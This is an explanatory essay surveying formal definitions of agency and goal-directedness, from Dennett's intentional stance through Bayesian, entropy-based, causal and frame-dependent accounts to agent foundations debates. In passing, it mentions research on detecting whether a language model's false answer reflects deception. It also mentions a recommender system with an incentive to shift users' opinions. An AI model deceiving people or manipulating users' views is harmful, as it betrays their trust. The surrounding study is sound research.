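A person playing chess against a computer can't follow its circuits or its program fast enough to predict its next move. But they can work out the best move for a player who wants to win, and expect the computer to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of beliefs and desires on this kind of prediction, and researchers have since turned his account into formulas.

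### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances towards a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of nature to its parts, which would work in principle but take far too much calculation. From the *design stance*, we assume that every part does its job, and follow the program step by step. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for that, even for their designers. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer has certain goals and information, and work out the most rational move.

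An *intentional system* is anything, including an animal, whose behaviour we can explain and predict in the third way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, because we assume it believes each is where it sees it and wants to eat and avoid danger. We can't work out the belief and the desire separately, because a mouse that walked up to the cat might not have seen it, or might have some strange desire. Dennett accepts this circularity, and relies on natural selection to make animals' goals and behaviour mostly sensible.

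On this account, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. The computer's opponent can take the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance, and its repairman the physical stance, without any of them being wrong.

### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

One objection to identifying agents by prediction is that it makes agency a matter of opinion. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would never need the intentional stance, so it seems that for them we would have no beliefs.

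He replies in *The intentional stance* that the Martians would miss patterns in human behaviour that are objective but can be described only from that stance. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend at the station at six. She may take the bus, cycle if the bus doesn't come, or walk if her bicycle has a puncture. The Martians could calculate each journey in advance, but they wouldn't see what the journeys have in common unless they noticed her goal. An observer can choose whether to look for such a pattern, but that choice doesn't affect whether the pattern exists.

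Some patterns deserve more attention than others. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares an object's centre of gravity with his own "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost. Both points are well defined, but physicists can use only the first. He says centres of gravity are real because they are "(somehow) good abstract objects", which leaves open what makes one good. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system really has a pattern only if a short program can compute our interpretation of it. This would exclude interpretations that need a long list of special cases.

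A harder objection is that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency and a good mimic counts as an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the more moderate view that the usefulness of the intentional stance is at least good evidence of real agency. If a mimic behaved like an agent in every possible situation, the difference between them would not matter to someone who only wants predictions. But we observe a system in only some situations, and its behaviour in the others may well depend on how it works inside.

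*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that AI safety researchers stop arguing about whether future systems will "be agents". Researchers who follow this advice still need a way to compare the stances.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the comparison with Bayes' rule. They consider a system that receives inputs and gives outputs, and two sets of hypotheses about it. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* hypothesis is a goal, which the system pursues with occasional mistakes. Each set makes one overall prediction, the average of its members' predictions weighted by their prior probabilities. Then

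odds of agent to device = prior odds × P(outputs | agents) / P(outputs | devices).

Suppose we watch a system make ten moves, and the goal hypothesis gives each move a probability of 0.9 while the device hypothesis gives each 0.5. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. If we started with even odds, we should now be 99.7% sure that the system is an agent. If we started with odds of 1 to 100 because we thought agents were rare, the odds are now only about 3.6 to 1 in favour. Ten more moves like these would raise them to about 1,275 to 1, so enough evidence can overcome a low prior, as long as the two hypotheses keep making different predictions.

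Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a prior probability of one half each. They find it harder to choose priors within the two sets. One option is to include every rule that a program can compute, and to give a program of length ℓ the weight 2⁻ˡ. But a single program can take any goal and work out the best action. We can use it to describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of digits to the description. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed a fixed limit, however long we watch.

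They suggest a prior that also counts a program's running time, which makes devices that plan less probable. The time agents spend planning isn't counted, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice. This may work, but they give no reason to double the length rather than, say, triple it.

### A triangle and four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter moves a triangle up, down, left or right. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle wants to reach a particular balloon, and all error rates are considered equally likely beforehand. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on which of six kinds of cell is in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last move and cell type, each with its own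 probabilities for the four possible next moves.

The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to the moves. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
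| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight route gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The clumsy route gives nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a long route provides more evidence.

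The figure of 30.3 for the triangle that changes its target comes from a version in which agents may switch goals. Without that option the figure is 92.1, and the same path is classified as a device's. The result for the wall-follower may similarly depend on the list of goals, which didn't include "avoid walls".

The random triangle gets a 92% probability of being a device, but this only means that the device hypotheses fit its moves less badly than the agent hypotheses did. A hypothesis that gave each move a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, which is lower, and so better, than either.

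Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as being on a "knife edge". The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. If they also predict the same behaviour, observing the thermostat will not change the odds between them, which will depend only on the prior.

Orseau and colleagues discuss part of the Go program AlphaGo, a neural network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the position, like a device, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. They don't discuss chess programs, but by the same reasoning a strong one is an agent, at least to an observer who can work out good moves. An observer who already had the program's code and plenty of computing power might prefer the device description, and Orseau and colleagues accept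 that the probability is subjective in this sense.

### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score that measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves left or right. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but a real one makes mistakes, so we need predictions for every level of skill. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it with the highest entropy, since that policy assumes nothing else about the mouse. In situation s, it chooses action d with a probability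 proportional to

exp(β U(s, d)),

where U(s, d) is the expected utility of d. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. With n possible actions, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of the mouse is the highest value, over all β, of the average of

ln P(d | s) − ln(1/n),

where P(d | s) is the probability just described and the average is over what the mouse actually does.

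Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns this a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score instead.

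Choosing the best β also makes the score independent of the scale of the utilities. With β fixed at 1, the average logarithm for the perfect mouse would be −0.13, and doubling the utilities would raise it to −0.018, so the same mouse would seem more goal-directed just because we had used larger numbers.

Every policy fits some utility function, so MacDermott and colleagues have the researcher first choose a target, such as the cheese, and consider only utility functions that depend on it. A mouse that always turns left then scores 0, because it gets the cheese only half the time and no β predicts its turns better than chance. If the target were the mouse's own movements, the same mouse would score the full 0.69 for wanting to turn left.

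They tested the score on a 4-by-10 grid, where the system must reach a corner while wind blows it towards a cliff. The score fell almost to zero as policies made deliberate mistakes more often. The policy with the fewest mistakes scored 2.4 for the reward it was built to pursue, but 26.1 for the best utility function a neural network could find. So a low score for one goal, even the one its designers intended, doesn't show that a system has no goal.

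In a second test, they enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. Optimal policies scored 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. They say the scores fell because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, though this doesn't explain the small rise at four squares. When the network could choose the utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because an optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares however many others there are.

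MacDermott and colleagues don't apply the measure to a thermostat or a chess program, but their formulas allow it. If the target is whether the room is comfortable, a thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A chess program that chooses among 30 legal moves could score up to ln 30 = 3.4 per move. To find its actual score, we would have to know how much each move helps it win, which is far too much to calculate.

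The choice of variables can change these results. A rock can do only one thing, so it scores ln 1 = 0. But if we list "move" as an option that the rock never takes, and make its position the target, it scores 0.69 for the goal of staying where it is.

Another weakness is that MEG covers only the situations that actually arise. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might separate true goals from accidental ones by changing the environment and seeing which goals still predict behaviour.

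### States that can be read as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know all of a system's internal states and how inputs change them. They test whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs.

Their main tool is an *interpretation map*, which assigns a belief to each internal state. A belief here is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of an imagined world. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief changes exactly as Bayes' rule requires. To count as an agent, the machine must also give the best output for its current belief, judged by rewards that are part of the imagined world. (A decision problem with hidden states and rewards of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, the POMDP of the title.)

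In their example, the machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. When m is at least 0.1188, the input 1 moves it to

9/5 − 72/(5m + 60).

From m = 0.5 it therefore goes to 0.648. The rule looks arbitrary until we read m as the probability that a hidden state is A and not B. In the imagined world, the machine's action at this point leads to A with probability 50% if the state was A and 40% if it was B, so the chance of A becomes 45%. The input 1 then has probability 90% in A and 40% in B. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is

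(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405/0.625 = 0.648.

The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one, and the machine never receives the rewards. Biehl and Virgo chose this because an agent with a false picture of the world can still reason consistently from it.

A thermostat, which they don't discuss, easily meets the definition. Its two states can represent certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm, with a reward for heating only when it is cold. A chess program is harder to interpret in the natural way, as believing that the pieces are in certain places and wanting to win, because the definition requires the best action every time and a single second-best move rules this interpretation out.

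But another interpretation works for any machine without randomness. Imagine that the world is a copy of the machine that gets the same inputs and changes in the same way. The machine's state then amounts to a correct and certain belief about the copy's state. If we reward whatever output the machine gives in that state, the machine always acts optimally. This interpretation works even for a rock. Biehl and Virgo can accept this result because they define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation. Anyone who wants to know whether the machine itself is an agent has to restrict the imagined worlds, much as one has to choose the target for MEG.

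*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) returns to outward behaviour and makes no reference to internal states.

### Language models

MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's MEG with its own text as the target would not be very informative, because a policy that always gives a definite output gets the maximum score for its own outputs. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead starts from a task with a known goal and defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities, which the researchers infer from smaller tasks.

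Suppose a model can take measurements and average numbers correctly when asked to do either alone. If it is then asked for the best possible estimate of a length and answers after one noisy measurement, it has not used its full ability. Comparing what a model does with what it can do separates weak motivation from weak ability, which an ordinary test score mixes together. But by this standard a thermostat that heats whenever it detects cold is as goal-directed as a chess program at full strength, since both use all the ability they have.

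It is also hard to tell which beliefs and goals a model has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. We could say they believed it was in the bedroom, or that they believed it was on a flat surface. Both descriptions may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which is right. When a dog is near unattended food, we at least know its goal and can work out its belief, but researchers are often unsure of both in a language model. A false answer from the model might come from a wish to deceive or from a mistaken belief.

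Evidence from inside the model might help to distinguish such cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines it with behavioural evidence in a study of a model that moves around a grid. The researchers compare the model's moves with the best ones, change the grid in controlled ways, add further goals, and examine the model's internal representations.

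*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, treats agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat to a chess engine to a human who chooses and revises their own goals. It describes exact definitions of "goal" and "belief" as something to work towards. Researchers can already measure a system's time horizon, it says, meaning the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which the system succeeds about half the time, without those definitions.

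## Agents identified by causes and effects, 2020 to 2026

A score based on prediction depends mostly on what a system does in situations that actually arise. Since 2020, several researchers have asked instead what a system would do if someone disturbed it, or if its actions had different effects.

### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move from any state in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, even after a disturbance. The definition applies to the whole system, without first dividing it into an agent and an environment. Builders and their materials form such a system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day and still finish the planned house.

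A program that calculates √2 by repeated adjustment is another example. At each step it subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from its estimate x. If we overwrite the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step brings it to 2.916, and later steps bring it down to √2. From −1 it goes to −√2 instead, and from 100 each step overshoots further than the last, so Flint's claim that the program recovers from any number isn't quite right.

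A ball in a bowl-shaped valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and rolls back if we push it aside, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. Flint accepts that the ball and the valley form an optimising system, but a weak one, because it recovers from only a few kinds of disturbance. For example, a barrier on the slope stops the ball. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier.

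The robot also makes the system *retargetable*. By changing a few bits in its memory, we can make it carry the ball to the top instead, but no change that small would make a ball without a robot roll somewhere else. Flint suggests that this may be close to the concept of an agent. He doesn't expect every optimising system to contain an agent, though. For example, a tree grows back after someone cuts through its trunk, but we can't divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

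Whether a system fits the definition depends on how we describe its states. Flint says that billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all stop. But they all stop whichever ball we move, and if we describe them by their speeds as well as their positions, the states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny fraction of all possible states. If we take those states as the target, the billiard table is an optimising system, just as the valley is.

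A reader's review below the essay objects that Flint has described what mathematicians call an attractor and has left out learning. Flint acknowledges the connection to attractors. The reviewer thinks an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The ball cannot do this, because it would still roll downhill in a world where we wanted it at the top.

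### Requirements that gave nothing new

In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), researchers tried to find a measure of optimisation in the way Shannon had found one of information. They compared the probabilities of various outcomes if nobody acts with the probabilities after some action, and assumed a utility function over the outcomes. They had seven requirements, which we can group as follows:

- small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only a small difference to the measure;
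- multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference;
- the measure is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher expected utility means more optimisation;
- if an action leads to one of two sets of probabilities at random, its score is the weighted average of their scores;
- the measure is "interesting and not weird".

The researchers proved that a measure meets every requirement except the last if and only if it is expected utility, with zero set at the result of not acting and some choice of unit. The unit could be, for example, the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. Such a measure is hardly interesting, because it only repeats information already in the utility function. The researchers call the result moderately strong evidence of a conflict. It can't be a proof, because "interesting" has no exact meaning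 and a subtler choice of unit might still be useful.

They also tested a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, to score an outcome by how unlikely it is that one at least as good would happen if nobody acted. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely if nobody acts. Plan A gives the outcome worth 3 for certain. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so A scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. Plan B gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. The outcome worth 0 scores 0 bits and the outcome worth 4 scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so B averages 0.79 bits. B therefore scores higher than A, although its expected utility is 2, which is lower than both A's 3 and the 2.33 expected if nobody acts.

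Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging rule. His measure is the smallest change to the original probabilities that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility. Someone who changes the world drastically scores no higher if a small change would have done as well. With a similar rule for actions that make things worse, the measure meets the other formal requirements.

One reader questioned the requirement that higher utility means more optimisation. Getting away with armed robbery may be harder than holding a menial job, but the job pays more. So the list of requirements may combine two concepts, how good a result is and how hard it is to bring about, much as Hempel's principles combined two concepts of confirmation. The researchers themselves wondered whether they should have started from a clear use for the measure, like the one Shannon had in the coding theorem. According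 to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by an agent foundations group, researchers have not yet accepted any formal definition of an optimising system.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that a method that considers only what a system actually does, like that of Orseau and colleagues, could mistake this rock for an agent.

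The exact definition uses a causal model with an added *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. For example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of not slipping, and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

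If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If we change the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. It should also go left if we keep that chance at 0.9 but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

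The mouse needs time to learn, so we have to change the mechanism for a whole series of trials. If we move the cheese only once, after the mouse has settled on its rule, the mouse will still go right, even if it is an agent.

The algorithm for finding agents has three steps.

1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, change one of these, and see whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
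2. Whenever the mechanism of a variable V responds to the mechanism of a variable W, find out why. First, stop W from affecting anything else. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake. Then stop V from affecting anything else. If the response disappears, V was responding because of its consequences.
3. If both tests succeed, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities connected in this way belong to the same agent.

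The mouse's rule responds to where the cheese usually is. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the first test changes nothing. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese is, so the second test succeeds as well. The algorithm therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility. The rule also responds to the ice, but only as long as the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the position is only a means to getting the cheese.

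The rock's size doesn't respond to the width of the pipe, so the algorithm finds no agent there. Suppose we replace the thermostat's heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the machine, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reward. The finished program no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different program if actions had different effects during training.

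They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This describes a thermostat well, but the same reasoning would apply to a rock that a plumber had picked to fit a pipe. In both cases, including the designer may just add a person who was already an agent.

Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on how we communicate a change in the rules to it. It will play differently if it reads the rules from a file and we edit the file, but not if the rules are built into its code. People are easy to inform because we can talk to them. When a system doesn't adapt, it may not be an agent, or we may not have found a way to communicate the change to it.

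Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm labels everything correctly under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent always maximises its expected utility and that only decisions respond to other mechanisms for the sake of their consequences. The proof starts with a model whose decisions and utilities are already known, and shows that experiments can recover them. It doesn't show that the systems the algorithm identifies are the ones people call agents. Without the assumptions, the algorithm can also label non-decisions as decisions.

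The definition has helped correct mistakes about AI systems. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues showed that whether this works depends on how the developers made the model. If they trained it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, which would in turn change the system's policy. The original diagram of the proposal didn't distinguish this case from one where the proposal works.

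Even with this algorithm, the number of agents can depend on how much detail the model includes. In a common training method, one part of a program, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. A model that includes both parts contains two agents with different utilities, while a model that leaves out the critic contains one. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

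### Frame-dependence

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can say whether a system is an agent only relative to a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They argue that each of four properties of agents, mostly taken from Barandiaran and colleagues, requires such a choice.

- *A boundary.* When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a learning program, we can include its random-number generator and its whole neural network, or only the last few layers. Its best policy may depend on which we choose.
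- *Being the source of its actions.* Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables we put in it, as Kenton and colleagues themselves point out.
- *A goal.* Since some utility function fits any behaviour, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing just that. To exclude such goals we need a further principle, such as preferring simple ones.
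- *Adaptation.* Consider a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof that agency depends on one. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, following Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour.

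*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects to this conclusion because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly criticizes models that describe agents from the outside, including Kenton and colleagues' model, and looks for a definition within the system.

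A quantity can depend on a choice and still be objective once we have made that choice. A passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and both are facts. Shannon's entropy depends on probabilities that his formula doesn't specify. Similarly, once we have chosen the variables, an experiment can determine whether the mouse's rule responds to the cheese. For boundaries and variables, frame-dependence only adds a parameter to the definition.

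The choice of what counts as a real goal is different, because that is one of the main things we want to learn from a definition of agency. A frame that includes this choice already contains much of a candidate definition. Physicists can convert a speed measured from a train into one measured from a platform, but Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting between frames, such as those of two people who disagree about the broken thermostat's goal.

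They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that several principles are possible, and one may still be better than the rest. Von Mises's definition of randomness also depended on a choice of selection rules, and mathematicians found good reasons to reject some of the options. So the argument doesn't rule out a single definition of agency, though anyone who proposes one has to say which boundary and variables it applies to.

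### What a definition implies

We can also test a definition by what follows from it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts with an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can see which state it is in and can eventually reach any state from any other.

A simple goal is to reach a given state, either at the next step or at some later time. The agent may also have to achieve several such goals in order, and their number is the *depth* of the combined goal. Some goals can be met in more than one way, such as by repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent is a policy that receives a goal and chooses actions. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, it must succeed at least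 half as often as a perfect agent.

Richens and colleagues prove that one can work out the environment's probabilities from such a policy. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.1 for one with δ = 0.5. If the second agent can handle goals of depth 10,001, its bound falls to 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

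The proof uses choices between two results that can't both happen. For example, suppose that pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We can give a perfect agent 100 presses and have it choose which result to aim for, the door opening at most k times or more than k times. It shows its choice by its first action. It will choose "more than k" when k is 29 or less and "at most k" when k is 30 or more. From the point where it switches, we can infer that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two results are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less accurate.

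Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need such a model. If one lever opens the door more often than any other, the agent will press it whether it works 90% of the time or 20%, so we can't infer the actual number from its choice. An agent also doesn't have to know much about rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001 and n is 101, the error can be more than four times P.

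These results count in favour of the definition. People who can carry out many long plans in a place do seem to know how it works, and the definition doesn't imply that a thermostat must contain a model of the weather, which would have counted against it. But an agent "contains" a model here only in the weak sense that we could work one out from the actions it chooses for different goals. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also contain a model in this sense, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

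The definition is also much narrower than the intuitive concept. A thermostat, a bacterium and an ordinary chess program don't accept new goals of this kind, and no person could come close to the best possible result for every goal of depth 100. It works better as a definition of a *general* agent.

Even so, Richens and colleagues provide what Lakatos's method needs, a claim about all agents of a certain kind and a proof that others can examine. The proof has already led to weaker conditions. Richens and colleagues note that it requires the agent to be competent at only n of the goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reduces the requirement to goals made up of only two different subgoals, and extends the result to randomness and to agents that see only part of their environment.

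### A necessary condition

Another approach is to prove or propose a necessary condition for agency without claiming that it is sufficient. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* divides systems into three classes and holds that only Class III systems can be agents. A Class I system has no memory and only passes on its input, perhaps amplified or with some noise. A Class II system can transform its input and remember earlier inputs, but it always follows the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done.

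The condition excludes thermostats, but the paper isn't clear about which class they belong to. It lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, an engineering term for the same thing, in Class II. By the paper's description, we should be able to recover a Class I system's input from its output, apart from the noise, but we can't work out a room's temperature just from knowing that the heating is on.

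Classes II and III are also hard to separate. A program that learns changes the numbers that determine its responses, so it seems to belong to Class III. But we can count those numbers as part of its memory and the learning procedure as a fixed rule for updating them, which puts the same program in Class II. Abel and colleagues describe this choice when discussing adaptation, so the proposal needs something like a frame even though it rejects frame-dependence.

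The condition is far from sufficient, as the paper acknowledges. A spring that softens with use meets it, because the spring's own activity changes how it responds. The spring would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, though, because it doesn't soften in order to achieve anything.

### Definitions for AI products

Companies that sell "AI agents" need a definition for a different purpose, to distinguish one kind of software from another. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes several such definitions. The AI company Anthropic defines agents as systems in which language models direct their own work and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, requires only that a language model decide what the application does next. Both definitions exclude bacteria and people, but neither company was trying to describe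 them.

Bent cites a 1995 warning by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent: it must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep an up-to-date record of its environment's state. Systems that meet these requirements can differ in degree on five scales, including autonomy and the complexity of their goals. Bent calls this "agenticness" to distinguish it from the philosophical concept of agency.

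Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from processes: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A program that restarts servers when they fail does what its developers decided in advance. A system built on a language model can receive a goal in ordinary words and work out a course of action that nobody wrote down. Foster thinks engineers need this distinction because they have good methods for controlling programs with specified behaviour, but much weaker ones for programs that decide what to do while they run.

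That is the kind of practical reason Carnap wanted for drawing the line. But the definition doesn't explain what it means to pursue a goal, so it can't be used to decide whether a thermostat pursues one. The engineering definitions also classify some ordinary products differently. Foster requires agents to decide for themselves when to act, rather than only respond to requests. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires perception, intent, a judgement of what matters, constraints and feedback, but allows a system that acts only when told to. A coding assistant that waits for a request and then works on it for an hour can therefore be an agent by Ferreira's definition, but it seems to lack one of the four properties Foster requires of an agentic system.

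## How agent foundations researchers say agency should be defined, 2013 to 2026

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals and reasoning, mainly to make AI safer. Since 2013, its researchers have argued about how to find a definition of agency, mostly in online essays and their comments. Most of these arguments did not go through journal review, but researchers discuss their method more openly in them than in the technical papers.

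### From philosophy to engineering

In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used causation to illustrate the path he hoped research on safe AI would follow. For centuries philosophers asked how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes learn this without experiments, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds.

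For example, suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet a lawn. In records kept over many days, the rain and the sprinkler are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with wet grass. If the wet grass caused both, the sprinkler would tend to run on rainy days. So we can rule out wet grass as their common cause from the records alone, unless some coincidence hides the correlation.

Muehlhauser thought other topics had progressed less. Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction was already mathematics, but engineers had managed only approximations for very limited uses. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality", that two players who reason alike should cooperate because each will do what the other does, also seemed to have mostly become mathematics. Muehlhauser wrote "seemed" because people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something than at turning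 mathematics into engineering. Some experts had claimed that Solomonoff's method solves the whole problem of learning from experience, but Muehlhauser thought they were wrong for subtle reasons. One gap, which AIXI shares, is that the method can't consider a world that contains it.

His main example, Pearl's mathematics of causation, is also less complete than it looks. It helps researchers learn what generally causes a kind of event, but Pearl and Halpern went through three definitions of what it means to cause a particular event, and Halpern doesn't claim to have proved the last one right.

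### Deconfusion and doubts about its use

In its 2018 research update, MIRI named its approach "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Demski quotes the update in *Deconfusion*.

Adam Shimi, who was trying to define goal-directedness, later described the signs of this kind of confusion. People contradict themselves, or change what a word means partway through an argument without noticing. Two people may disagree for hours and never find a case on which they differ. Shimi compared the problem to writing a program when you know the right output for only a few inputs, which don't tell you what to do with a new one. In the same way, someone can be sure that a person is an agent and a rock isn't, but have no answer for a thermostat.

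A year before MIRI introduced the term, the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant, published an assessment of this research by the head of its technical AI safety work. The case for the research went roughly as follows. Advanced AI systems will have huge effects, and people may at some point be unable to intervene. Designers without a satisfactory description of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. So researchers should start by working out that description.

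The assessment accepted much of this but doubted that the descriptions would apply to real systems. Its author knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in one. AIXI came closest, and two accomplished machine learning researchers had called it a useful source of inspiration, which is much less than MIRI hoped for. The author gave a mature version of the research about a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other safety research, and about 10% after accounting for other research.

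Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work either. The author treated this as evidence against the work, but not as decisive, because few philosophers had championed MIRI's work on decision theory, which the author considered a significant advance.

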